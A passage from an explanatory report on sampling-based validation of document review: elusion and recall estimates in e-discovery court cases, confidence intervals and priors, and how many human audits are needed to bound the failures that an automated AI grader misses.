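Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) uses this rate to estimate that approximately 530 relevant documents remained in the null set, which had grown to 662,502 documents by June. Favro rounded the rate to 0.08%; without the rounding, the estimate is 553. He gave no confidence interval. For two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397, the exact two-sided 95% interval is 0.010% to 0.30%, or roughly 70 to 2,000 missed documents.

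Favro's use of the larger null set is questionable. Deal Genius had drawn its sample in March, when the null set was about 72,000 documents smaller. If the extra documents were added later, they had no chance of selection, so the sample provides no evidence about them. Deal Genius did not explain why its figures had changed. For the original 590,706 documents, the estimate is 493 missed documents, with an interval of about 60 to 1,780.

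Each relevant document in the sample represented about 246 documents in the original null set, so a third relevant document would have raised the estimate by half, from 493 to 739. An error or a strict reading on one borderline email would have been enough to make that difference. The reviewers worked for Deal Genius and presumably knew that every document they were judging came from the null set. The confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for errors in judging relevance.

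### Which documents count as found

To calculate recall, Favro would also have needed the number of relevant documents Deal Genius had found. His order contains two possible figures. One is the 54 documents from the redone searches. The other is the "well over two thousand" additional documents that Deal Genius produced after fact-gathering had officially ended, because its earlier efforts had been incomplete. The table shows recall for each figure, using the larger null set and treating every produced document as relevant.

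| Documents counted as found | If 70 were missed | If 550 were missed | If 2,000 were missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 44% | 9% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 78% | 50% |

The same elusion test is therefore consistent with a search that missed almost everything and with one that missed almost nothing.

The larger figure is arguably the fairer one, because Deal Genius was testing the null set for any document material to the lawsuit, and the comparison should then count every such document it had found with any keywords. But Favro did not report how many of the two thousand were relevant, or how many documents Deal Genius had produced before fact-gathering closed. The lower figure would be right for judging the redone searches alone, but only if the missed documents were limited to those that these searches were meant to find. Favro did not calculate recall, and the figures in his order are not enough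 to determine it. To estimate recall properly, Deal Genius would also have had to sample the documents it had produced, as the protocol in the next section requires.

### The 28 documents that the sample did not contain

After the elusion test, O2COOL asked Deal Genius to search the null set for emails that mentioned neck fans and either of two named people. The search returned 28 documents, and Deal Genius judged all of them relevant. O2COOL then asked for a broader search without the word "neck", which returned 18 new documents, or 50 counting related emails and attachments. Deal Genius refused to review them.

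Favro ordered it to do so. One of his reasons was that the 28 documents cast doubt on the elusion test, because none of them had appeared in the sample. This inference is wrong. The sample contained 2,397 of 590,706 documents, so any given document had about a 0.41% chance of being in it. The chance that a properly drawn sample would miss all 28 is:

(1 − 2,397 ÷ 590,706)²⁸ = 0.89

A sound test would therefore have missed all of them about nine times in ten. Deal Genius would have had to sample about 14,400 documents to have an even chance of including at least one. The search would have had to return about 740 relevant documents for a sample of 2,397 to have less than a 5% chance of missing them all.

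The 28 documents are also consistent with the estimate Favro had just calculated. If about 530 relevant documents remained in the null set, a well-chosen search should have been able to find some of them. A search that found nothing would have been equally consistent with the sample, since the missing documents might have concerned other people or products.

Favro also objected that the null set contained a lot of irrelevant email. The court had ordered Deal Genius to review about four years of messages, but Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes, which held 362,580 and 292,047 emails. Two other mailboxes, apparently limited to the right period, held about 91,000 each. Favro wrote that including so many irrelevant documents "skews the ability" of the sample to capture relevant ones.

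Irrelevant documents lower the elusion rate without biasing the estimated number of misses, but they make that estimate less precise because reviewers spend time on email that could not have been relevant. Suppose half of the original null set came from outside the four years and contained nothing relevant. If Deal Genius had removed that half before sampling, the elusion rate would have doubled, and a sample of the same size would have contained about four relevant documents on average instead of two. The estimate would still have been about 490 missed documents, but with four finds the 95% interval would have narrowed from 60–1,780 to about 130–1,260.

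Favro was still right that a low elusion rate did not show that the search was adequate. He cited Grossman and Cormack's objection that elusion leaves out the documents a search found, and the table above shows how much this matters here. He also pointed out that when a null set is large and relevant documents are rare, the parties may want to try more keywords even if the elusion rate is low.

The order to review the 50 documents could be justified without the argument about the sample, because Deal Genius had not disputed that the documents were relevant and reviewing them would take very little time. O2COOL had missed a seven-day deadline for raising problems with the elusion test, but Favro held that Deal Genius had waived the point by agreeing to the first extra search. The results of that search also gave a practical reason to run another. All 28 documents it found were relevant, whereas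 reviewers of the random sample had to read about 1,200 documents for each relevant one and would have needed to read about 34,000 to find 28. A random sample can be used to estimate how many relevant documents were missed, but retrieving them takes far less reading with a targeted search.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn: a court declines to order disclosure

Deal Genius had agreed to test its null set and report the results. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), the plaintiffs asked a federal court in Northern California to require similar disclosure from a party that had not agreed to it. The plaintiffs, who subscribe to LinkedIn Premium, accuse the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn planned to run 25 keyword searches on the files of 19 people, which left 204,444 documents. Relativity aiR, a review tool built on large language models, would then classify those documents by relevance, and lawyers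 would check samples of the results.

The plaintiffs asked for recall, precision and elusion estimates with 95% confidence intervals. Favro, in *"Search, Forward" with AI*, quotes the rest of their list from a court filing. They wanted to know the size of the validation sample, how LinkedIn had treated borderline documents, whether the lawyers could see the tool's decisions while checking them, and what had happened to files the tool could not analyse. They also wanted new results each time LinkedIn added another group of documents. These requests cover several weaknesses in the Deal Genius test, including a null set that grew after sampling and reviewers who were probably not blinded.

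Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request for two reasons, which eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length. First, LinkedIn had already done what the parties' discovery order required. Under paragraph 5(a), a party had to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out documents. Beeler classed Relativity aiR as a form of TAR, and LinkedIn had disclosed it and answered follow-up questions.

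Her second reason was that the plaintiffs were seeking "discovery on discovery", meaning evidence about how an opponent searched for documents rather than about the case itself. Courts disfavour such requests because the answers seldom bear on the merits and are rarely worth the cost, but they allow them when the requesting party can show a specific deficiency in what it received. Beeler held that speculation was not enough. The only deficiency the plaintiffs had identified was the number of documents under review, 204,444, which she did not consider evidence that anything was missing.

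Lawyers who represent companies have defended the ruling. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) argues that the producing party is generally best placed to decide how to search its own data, and that a judge should not second-guess a reasonable process without concrete evidence that it failed. On this view, using a language model for the review does not entitle the other side to more information. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds that generative AI has made discovery faster and sometimes cheaper, but not free. Companies use it to cut costs, and the firm objects when opponents treat it as a reason to demand more.

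*Deal Genius* illustrates another drawback of disclosure. Two relevant documents in a sample led to months of argument over more searches, although the sample was too small to show whether the original search was good or bad. A company in LinkedIn's position could reasonably fear that disclosing an imprecise estimate would start a similar dispute.

The main difficulty with Beeler's rule is that the requesting party cannot inspect the null set, and an elusion test is one of the few ways to discover that a search has failed. Without one, the requesting party needs some other sign, such as an email that refers to a missing attachment, or a document that the producing party did not hand over but a third party has. O2COOL could point to more than two thousand documents that Deal Genius had produced late. But if a search misses a whole subject, the documents it returns may contain no trace of the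 omission.

Johnston had not required any such evidence in *City of Rockford*, where he ordered the sample as a routine check on a search that had not yet taken place. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because Johnston was deciding what the parties' discovery order should contain, while Beeler was applying one already in force. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that Beeler's order is not binding precedent.

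The elusion estimate the plaintiffs wanted would have covered only documents that Relativity aiR rejected, not those that the 25 keyword searches had already excluded. The plaintiffs also asked Beeler to make LinkedIn run the tool on everything, without keywords. She refused because they had not shown that the keywords were too narrow and because the files of just two of the 19 people came to about 800 gigabytes. She did order the two sides to discuss the keywords.

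A week after Beeler signed her order, the same court approved an agreement in *James v. Cerebras Systems* that covered both stages. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to disclose their elusion rates and the prompts they gave the AI. If one of them used keywords before the AI review, the other could sample the documents the keywords excluded. Minerva26 advises parties who want elusion estimates to negotiate for them in the discovery protocol at the start of a case, while they still have leverage.

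## Estimating recall from separate samples: the Broiler Chicken protocol

Deal Genius sampled only its null set, so its test could not show what share of the relevant documents it had found. A more complete design, from a group of lawsuits against chicken producers called *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, also samples the documents that a party judged relevant and those that its reviewers read and rejected. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) applied this design to every party in the case. The special master, Maura Grossman, whose objections to elusion appear above, signed the order.

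### Three groups and one blended sample

The procedure starts once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents. The party divides its collection into documents that the review identified as relevant, documents that a human reviewer rejected, and documents that the software ranked too low for anyone to read. It draws 500 at random from the first group, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third. A party that used no software has no third group, so it draws 2,500 from the second.

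The party then mixes the 3,000 documents into one set, with no indication of which group each came from or how anyone had labeled it. A lawyer who knows the subject of the case judges them all. The party scales each group's result up to the size of the group and calculates:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected + never reviewed)

An AI developer has the same three groups if ordinary reviewers check the grader's flags: flags they confirmed, flags they dismissed, and unflagged outputs. Suppose a collection of a million documents gives these results:

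| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Each sampled document represents | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged relevant | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 100 | 45,000 |
| Rejected by a reviewer | 150,000 | 500 | 15 | 300 | 4,500 |
| Never reviewed | 800,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

Estimated recall is 45,000 ÷ 57,500, or 78%. One more relevant document in the unreviewed sample would raise the estimated number missed from 12,500 to 12,900 and lower recall by about half a percentage point. In *Deal Genius*, one more would have raised the estimate of missed documents by half, because it was based on two relevant documents rather than the 35 here. Gilbert's order does not require a confidence interval, but in this example the 95% interval for recall would be about 72% to 83%.

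Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but is not a pass mark. A lower recall may be acceptable if the missed documents are duplicates or of marginal interest, and a higher one may be inadequate if they are important. The producing party must therefore hand over any relevant documents in the sample that it had not produced, unless they are privileged. It also discloses which group each of the 3,000 documents belongs to and how the expert labeled it. The two sides then discuss whether the review is complete, and the special master decides if they disagree. If many important documents still seem to be missing, the review continues and the party may have to repeat the validation.

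Human reviewers rarely achieve recall above 70% to 80% when a second person's judgments serve as the gold standard, so a guide in that range is not as low as it may seem. Grossman and Cormack cite three studies in which reviewers' average recall was 59%, 50% and 52%. In the first, individual reviewers' recall ranged from 25% to 80%.

### What an elusion test leaves out

If the party in the example had sampled only the unreviewed documents, it would have accepted all 50,000 documents in the first group as relevant and estimated recall at 50,000 ÷ 58,000, or 86%. Correcting the 50,000 to 45,000 lowers this only to 85%. The rest of the drop, from 85% to 78%, comes from the 4,500 relevant documents that a reviewer had read and rejected. An elusion sample cannot contain them because it covers only documents that nobody read.

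Sampling the first group matters more when precision is low. If only 100 of its 500 sampled documents were relevant, the party would have found about 10,000 relevant documents, and recall would be 44%. The calculation based on the elusion sample alone would still give 86%.

Real reviews have produced gaps of this size. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) applied both methods to a review of 169,000 documents. In the five comparisons listed in ACEDS's summary of the study, *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, the elusion-based method overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In the comparison with the largest gap, it gave 91% and the other method gave 55%. Both sources have an interest in the question. Grossman co-authored the study, and Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, advises plaintiffs'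 lawyers, who usually want more validation from the other side.

A 2026 working paper from the law firm Redgrave, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review* by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, found a similar gap. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes the paper's test collection as 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid records from Mallinckrodt, the drug company in *City of Rockford*. A team of 24 people reviewed them with software that learned from their decisions. According to ACEDS, a sample of the documents the software had discarded contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier labels, and the recall estimated from that sample was 64%.

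Both figures were correct for the groups they covered. The software had shown relevant documents to the reviewers, who had rejected some of them, and it had then learned from those mistakes. (A generative-AI tool reviewing the same collection found 88% of the relevant documents.)

Some courts have required separate samples rather than an elusion sample alone. *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) describes the *Insulin Pricing* litigation, in which the defendant Express Scripts wanted to validate its review with an elusion sample. Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh was reluctant to impose the plaintiffs' method, because a producing party usually knows best how to search its own files. But Express Scripts had not shown that its proposal was reasonable, so she ordered it to follow *Broiler Chicken*. ACEDS reports that the court handling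 passenger lawsuits against Uber also rejected an elusion-only test and required samples of 500, 500 and 2,000.

### Why the expert should not know a document's origin

Reviewers who know that a document comes from the null set also know that marking it relevant will make their client's search look worse. The reviewers in *Deal Genius* presumably knew this. Suppose an expert in the worked example knew which documents were unreviewed and marked five of the 20 relevant ones as not relevant because they seemed borderline. The estimated number missed would fall from 12,500 to 10,500, and estimated recall would rise from 78% to 81%.

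An expert reviewing a blended sample cannot apply a stricter standard only to the unreviewed documents. If the expert dismissed a quarter of the relevant documents in every group, the found and missed totals would both fall by a quarter, so estimated recall would stay at 78%.

Hiding each document's source from the expert gives less protection if the borderline documents are concentrated in one group. The original review probably found most of the obviously relevant documents, so a larger share of the missed ones may be borderline. An expert who is strict about every document would then reject a larger share of the missed documents than of the found ones, which would raise the recall estimate.

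The requesting party can partly check for this, because it receives a table identifying the produced documents that the expert judged irrelevant (50 in the worked example) and already has copies of them. If many of them look relevant, the expert's standard was probably too strict. The requesting party cannot make the same check on unproduced documents, because the producing party does not have to hand over those the expert judged irrelevant.

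The expert may also have taken part in the original review, which Gilbert's order allows. Such an expert might recognise some documents and remember how the team labeled them.

### Recall across several stages

The order measures recall only among documents that entered the review. It assumes that any keywords or other filters applied beforehand were adequate. If a keyword search kept 70% of the relevant documents and the review found 78% of those, overall recall would be 0.70 × 0.78, or about 55%.

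Grossman and Cormack calculate how such losses accumulate over a keyword search, followed by software, followed by human reviewers:

| Recall at each stage | Keywords, software and reviewers | Software and reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 49% |
| 85% | 61% | 72% |

Leaving cost aside, they therefore advise against filtering documents by keyword before using review software. Keyword searches often have recall well below 70%. In the legal track of TREC, a series of search experiments run by a US government institute, average keyword recall was 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. If a keyword filter must come first, they recommend broad terms, since software can handle many more irrelevant documents than human reviewers can.

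People can mistake the recall of one stage for the recall of the whole process. In the *Biomet* hip-implant litigation in 2013, the court concluded that the search had missed a fairly modest number of documents. Grossman and Cormack point out that the keywords alone had an estimated recall of about 60%, so recall after the software and human review must have been substantially lower.

Multiplying the stages' recalls gives the exact overall recall when each is measured among the relevant documents that reached that stage. An evaluator might instead test the keywords and the software separately on the full collection. If both tend to miss the same documents, such as badly scanned letters, the product will be too low because it counts some losses twice.

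An auditor can avoid the multiplication by also sampling the documents that the keywords excluded, as a fourth group. The *Broiler Chicken* order instead let the requesting party propose a limited number of people whose email would go to the software without a keyword filter.

### Why recall estimates tend to be too high

Even with random samples and a perfect reviewer, the average recall estimate can be higher than the true recall. Webber gives an example in which a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves 100,000 unretrieved, of which 3,000 are relevant, so true recall is 25%. An auditor samples 100 documents from each group.

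On average, the auditor finds three relevant documents in the sample of 100 that the search did not retrieve, where each sampled document represents 1,000. The table shows how the recall estimate depends on the number found, assuming that exactly half of the retrieved sample is relevant.

| Relevant documents in the unretrieved sample | Chance | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
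| 2 | 23% | 33% |
| 3 | 23% | 25% |
| 4 | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 17% |
| 6 | 5% | 14% |

Finding three fewer than average raises the recall estimate by 75 percentage points, while finding three more lowers it by only 11. The high estimates therefore pull the average up to 31%. The estimated number of missed documents is still right on average, and the bias appears only when that number is used in the denominator of recall.

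Webber found that the bias is larger when relevant documents are rare, samples are small or recall is low. In the *Broiler Chicken* example, where the estimate is based on 35 misses, the bias is only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The same skew affects confidence intervals. The usual method, a normal approximation, takes the recall estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its estimated standard error. If the auditor finds three relevant documents in the unretrieved sample, this gives an interval of about 4% to 46%. If the auditor finds none, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 100%.

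Webber recommends a Bayesian method based on the beta-binomial distribution. For each side, the analyst starts with a weak prior, equivalent to having seen half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one. Combining this prior with the sample gives a probability distribution for the number of relevant documents on that side. A computer then draws a possible number from each side's distribution, calculates recall, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recall values form the interval.

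This method gives an interval of about 11% to 54% with three finds in the unretrieved sample, and about 29% to 100% with none. The second interval narrowly excludes the true recall of 25%, as a 95% interval sometimes will, but it still shows that recall could be low.

Webber compared the methods on a broad range of cases, on cases resembling electronic discovery, and on small collections with large samples. Intervals from the normal approximation often contained the true recall less frequently than their stated confidence level, even after he adjusted the approximation for skew. Intervals from the beta-binomial method contained it at or near the stated level, on average, in all three settings. When these intervals missed the true recall, they were about equally likely to be too high or too low.

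Webber notes that dividing a side into strata improves the estimate when the share of relevant documents differs between strata. Sampling more heavily from strata where the numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents are closer to equal improves it further, because sample results vary more there.

For dividing reviews between the two sides, what matters is the error in each side's count relative to the size of that count. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of relevant documents on the retrieved and unretrieved sides, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sample sizes, the best ratio for large collections is approximately:

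*n*₀ ÷ *n*₁ = √[((1 − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₀) ÷ ((1 − *p*₁) ÷ *p*₁)]

In Webber's example the ratio is 5.7, so the auditor should spend about 170 of the 200 reviews on the unretrieved side. That would lower the approximate standard error of recall from 10.8 to 8.9 percentage points. In the *Broiler Chicken* example, the best division of the 3,000 reviews would be about 110, 700 and 2,190. That would lower the standard error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points, so samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 were already close to the best.

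### An agreed protocol for generative-AI review

In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, authors accuse Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, of training language models on pirated books. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman approved the two sides' protocol in July 2026. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, the lawyer Kelly Twigger calls it the first agreement she has seen that sets separate rules for review by generative AI. By contrast, according to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, LinkedIn satisfied the court in *Schulte* by disclosing that people were checking samples of each type of result.

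A party that uses AI to decide what to produce must draw a random sample of the documents the AI excluded. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the sample must be large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. That means about 2,400 documents, the same as in *City of Rockford*. Twigger adds that the party must report recall, precision and the elusion rate. Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery* quotes the order as saying that the elusion rate "shall not exceed 3%". If the rate exceeds 3%, according to Twigger, the two sides must confer and the party must take corrective measures.

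Illman had already seen a dispute over these choices in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in 2024. According to the law firm Sidley, the parties disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. The plaintiffs proposed 98% confidence and a two-point margin of error, while OpenAI proposed 95% and five points. By the standard formula, the plaintiffs' terms require a sample of about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's about 385, so the sample in *James* falls between them. Cerebras's law firm also represents OpenAI in its copyright cases, and Twigger suspects that the firm's lawyers preferred a detailed agreement to another round of disputes.

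The 3% limit, like the 2% and 5% benchmarks mentioned earlier, is lenient when relevant documents are rare, although she regards it as demanding. In the worked example, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 24,000 missed relevant documents among those never reviewed, and recall would be 61%. If both reviewed groups contained only a tenth as many relevant documents, recall at the same elusion rate would be about 16%.

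The recall that the party must report is therefore more informative than the limit on elusion. But the protocol's sample-size rule applies only to excluded documents, and a reliable recall estimate also requires experts to judge the documents the AI selected. If reviewers reject some of those selections, the party should sample the rejected documents as well.

The agreement also covers documents that the audit might miss. Each side must disclose which files it kept from the AI, such as images, spreadsheets or badly scanned pages, and how it reviewed them instead. Before a party combines keywords with another method, it must compare how many documents are returned with and without the combination.

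A party has three business days to report any change to its prompts. A new prompt can change which documents the AI excludes, so a sample drawn before the change may not represent the review after it. Twigger points out that the underlying software may change as often as daily, and she thinks the parties may have to document each new version of the model.

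## How many audits are needed when failures are rare

The *Broiler Chicken* order calls for a sample of 2,000 documents from the group that nobody reviewed, and in the worked example that sample contained 20 relevant documents. AI failures can be much rarer. In the example from the first section, a grader screens a million outputs, catches 800 failures and misses 200 among the 999,000 it did not flag. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged outputs would contain 0.4 missed failures on average, and about two times in three it would contain none. A sample with no failures would still be consistent with about 1,500 missed failures, so the auditor could claim only that recall is at least 35%.

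### Audit size when the sample is clean

An auditor can choose the sample size by working backwards from *m*, the highest miss rate that would be acceptable. At that miss rate, the number of missed failures is caught × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*). Dividing by the number of unflagged outputs gives the highest acceptable elusion rate. By the rule of three, a clean sample of *n* outputs limits the elusion rate to about 3 ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives:

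*n* ≈ 3 × unflagged × (1 − *m*) ÷ (caught × *m*)

For a miss rate of 20%, this is 3 × 999,000 × 0.8 ÷ (800 × 0.2), or about 15,000 audits.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Missed failures allowed | Highest acceptable elusion rate | Audits, if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 0.080% | 3,700 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.020% | 15,000 |
| 10% | 89 | 0.0089% | 34,000 |
| 5% | 42 | 0.0042% | 71,000 |

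Small audits prove little when failures are this rare. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests language models that judge whether answers are faithful to source documents. Its human review supports an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of errors that a judge missed, which is what the rule of three gives for about 30 clean outputs. The review was meant to explain the judge's mistakes, not to estimate how common they were. In the running example, an elusion rate of 10% would mean almost 100,000 missed failures.

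The number of clean audits needed depends on the ratio of unflagged outputs to caught failures, so the size of the pool hardly matters by itself. A developer with 100 million outputs and the same base rate would also need about 15,000. The base rate matters a great deal, as the next table shows for a pool of a million outputs, a grader with 80% precision and recall, and a highest acceptable miss rate of 20%.

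| Base rate | Failures caught | Audits, if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 15,000 |
| 0.01% | 80 | 150,000 |
| 0.001% | 8 | 630,000 |

At two minutes per output, 15,000 audits would take 500 hours and 150,000 would take 5,000.

In the last row the formula would give 1.5 million audits, more than the number of unflagged outputs, because it doesn't account for each review leaving fewer outputs unexamined. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, use an exact test that does. The test is for researchers who let software choose which papers to read for a literature review and want to know when they can stop. It starts from the smallest number of missed papers that would put recall below the target. It then uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement,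 to calculate the chance that a random sample would contain as few of them as it did. If that chance is below 5%, the researchers can conclude that they have reached the target.

With eight failures caught and a recall target of 80%, three missed failures would be too many. The auditor has to review 63% of the unflagged outputs to reduce the chance of overlooking all three to 5%. In the running example, where the sample is only 1.5% of the pool, the exact test requires about 14,800 audits, almost the same number as the formula gives.

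If the grader catches nothing, the formula divides by zero, and even a very large clean sample cannot show that the miss rate is below 100%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for customer-transaction agents, describes a judge that reported no defects in one set of data. It concludes that, without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. Human audits could still put an upper bound on the number of missed failures in such a case, but not on the miss rate.

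### When the audit finds failures

If a grader missed exactly 200 failures, a sample of 15,000 unflagged outputs would contain none of them only 5% of the time. The auditor therefore needs a bound that also works when the sample contains one or more failures.

That is the exact binomial bound from the first section, which statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound. After *k* finds, it is the elusion rate at which the chance of *k* or fewer finds is exactly 5%. For a clean sample, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) solves the equation behind the rule of three for any error allowance γ (0.05 for 95% confidence):

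upper bound = 1 − γ^(1/*n*)

If the auditor finds one missed failure, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of finding at most one is 5%. Let λ be the average number of failures that a sample would contain at that rate. When failures are rare, the chance of finding none is close to *e*^(−λ) and the chance of finding exactly one is close to λ*e*^(−λ). Setting their sum, (1 + λ)*e*^(−λ), to 0.05 gives λ = 4.74, compared with 3.00 for a sample with no failures. In a sample of 15,000, each output represents 66.6 unflagged ones, so the bound is 316 missed failures.

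| Finds in 15,000 audits | Chance, if 200 were missed | Estimated missed | Upper bound on missed | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 200 | 80% |
| 1 | 15% | 67 | 316 | 72% |
| 2 | 22% | 133 | 419 | 66% |
| 3 | 22% | 200 | 516 | 61% |
| 4 | 17% | 266 | 610 | 57% |
| 5 | 10% | 333 | 700 | 53% |

The average number of finds would be three. In that case the estimate of 200 missed failures is exactly right, but the auditor can certify only that recall is at least 61%. Certifying 80% with a clean sample of 15,000 is realistic only for a grader that is considerably better than that. (A later section covers the chance of passing a fixed test.)

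Larger samples narrow the gap slowly. If missed failures turned up at their average rate, the auditor would need about 50,000 audits to certify a recall of 70%, and about 150,000 to certify 75%. The ordinary bound no longer holds if the auditor decides whether to enlarge the sample after seeing the first results. A later section on election audits explains methods that allow this.

In ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, Lilith Bat-Leah of the legal services company Epiq chooses a sample size that allows for some relevant documents in the sample. In her example, a search has found 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 documents unreviewed. To meet a recall target of 75%, the search can miss at most 1,333 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 1.33%. By the formula above, a sample of 225 would be enough if it contained no relevant documents, but she expects an elusion rate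 of about 0.65%, at which it would contain one or two. She therefore recommends sampling 1,078 documents, which meets the target even if up to seven of them are relevant. Her audit is much smaller than the ones in the running example because the documents she is looking for are about 30 times as common as the AI failures.

An auditor who wants an estimate, and not only an upper bound, has to choose a margin of error in proportion to the rate. As the *City of Rockford* sample showed, a fixed margin can be larger than the rate. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) shows that a fixed margin also makes the normal-approximation interval unreliable. With a sample of about 600, the size the standard formula gives for a margin of four percentage points, the interval contains a true rate of 1% about 93% of the time. It contains a true rate of 0.1% only 45% of the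 time and a rate of 0.01% 6% of the time, mainly because most samples at those rates contain no failures.

The recommended margin is between 10% and 50% of the rate itself. When failures are rare, the margin determines how many missed failures the auditor must find, and finding that many takes more audits when the elusion rate is lower.

| Margin, as a share of the rate | Finds needed | Audits at an elusion rate of 0.02% |
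|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 77,000 |
| 20% | 96 | 480,000 |
| 10% | 384 | 1.9 million |

The last figure is about twice the number of unflagged outputs, so in practice the auditor would have to review most of the pool. The table uses the simple formula. McGrath and Burke find that exact intervals need samples about 40% larger than this formula gives when the margin is 40%.

Exact bounds are conservative because they guarantee at least the stated confidence at every possible rate. Webber calculates that for samples of 20, a 95% exact interval contains the true rate 97.7% of the time on average. More general bounds can be far more conservative when failures are rare. Choi and colleagues derive one from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't take into account that most outputs are harmless. Estimating the elusion rate to within 0.02 percentage points with this bound would require about 46 million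 audits.

When the audits find no missed failures, the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the failure rate is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a major limitation when harmful outputs are rare, because showing that the rate is above zero takes a very large sample. In the running example, an auditor needs about 15,000 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure.

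### How far prior evidence can reduce the audit

The Bayesian method in the previous section started from a weak prior, but an auditor with earlier evidence can use a stronger one. The usual prior for an elusion rate is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which acts roughly like an earlier sample with *a* failures and *b* harmless outputs. After the auditor finds *k* failures in *n* audits, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The auditor's upper bound is the rate that has 95% of the probability below it.

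*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines how this affects samples with no finds. With a Beta(1, *b*) prior, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ (*n* + *b*), so the prior counts as *b* clean audits. The table shows how many more clean audits the auditor would need in the running example to bring the upper bound on missed failures down to 200.

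| Prior | Clean audits still needed |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), every rate equally likely | 15,000 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 9,600 |
| Beta(1, 5,000) | 10,000 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 5,000 |
| Beta(1, 15,000) | 0 |

The last prior meets the target before anyone has audited an output, so the conclusion comes entirely from the assumption.

The first two priors are both supposed to represent almost no information, yet one requires over 5,000 more audits than the other. The Jeffreys prior does not give the guarantee that an exact 95% bound does, because if the grader had missed 200 failures, a sample of 9,600 would contain none of them about 15% of the time. Statisticians often use it because its two-sided intervals are accurate on average. Winkler and colleagues point out that supposedly neutral priors are unrealistic for rare events. Both priors here give an even chance that the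 rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe about a serious side effect of a drug, or about missed failures in a million mostly harmless outputs.

They prefer a prior based on real knowledge. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they choose a prior with that average and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. With this prior, the upper bound falls to 0.11%. Reaching that bound with the rule of three would have taken about 2,700 patients without a reaction.

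This prior is nominally equivalent to only 28 patients, but it puts most of its probability very close to zero, and observing 167 patients without a reaction removes much of the rest. A Beta(1, *b*) prior with the same average would give a bound of about 0.36%. Two people who agree on the expected rate can therefore report bounds that differ by a factor of three. An auditor who uses a prior should also report the bound without it, so readers can see how much of the result comes from the audits.

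An earlier audit is the obvious source of a prior for an AI developer. If 10,000 audits last month were all clean, Beta(1, 10,000) is roughly the right prior, and 5,000 clean audits this month would be enough. That holds only if the elusion rate has not changed. A new model, a new kind of user or a change to the grader's prompt could make last month's results irrelevant. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the sequences of steps it reads, so evaluators cannot in general apply rates measured on one agent (an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps) to another.

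With prior odds, an auditor can also calculate how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. If a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts is weak evidence against the higher rate, multiplying its odds by 0.77. In the running example, suppose the grader missed either 200 failures or 100, and the auditor considers the two equally likely. A clean sample of 15,000 would reduce the probability of 200 from 50% to 18%.

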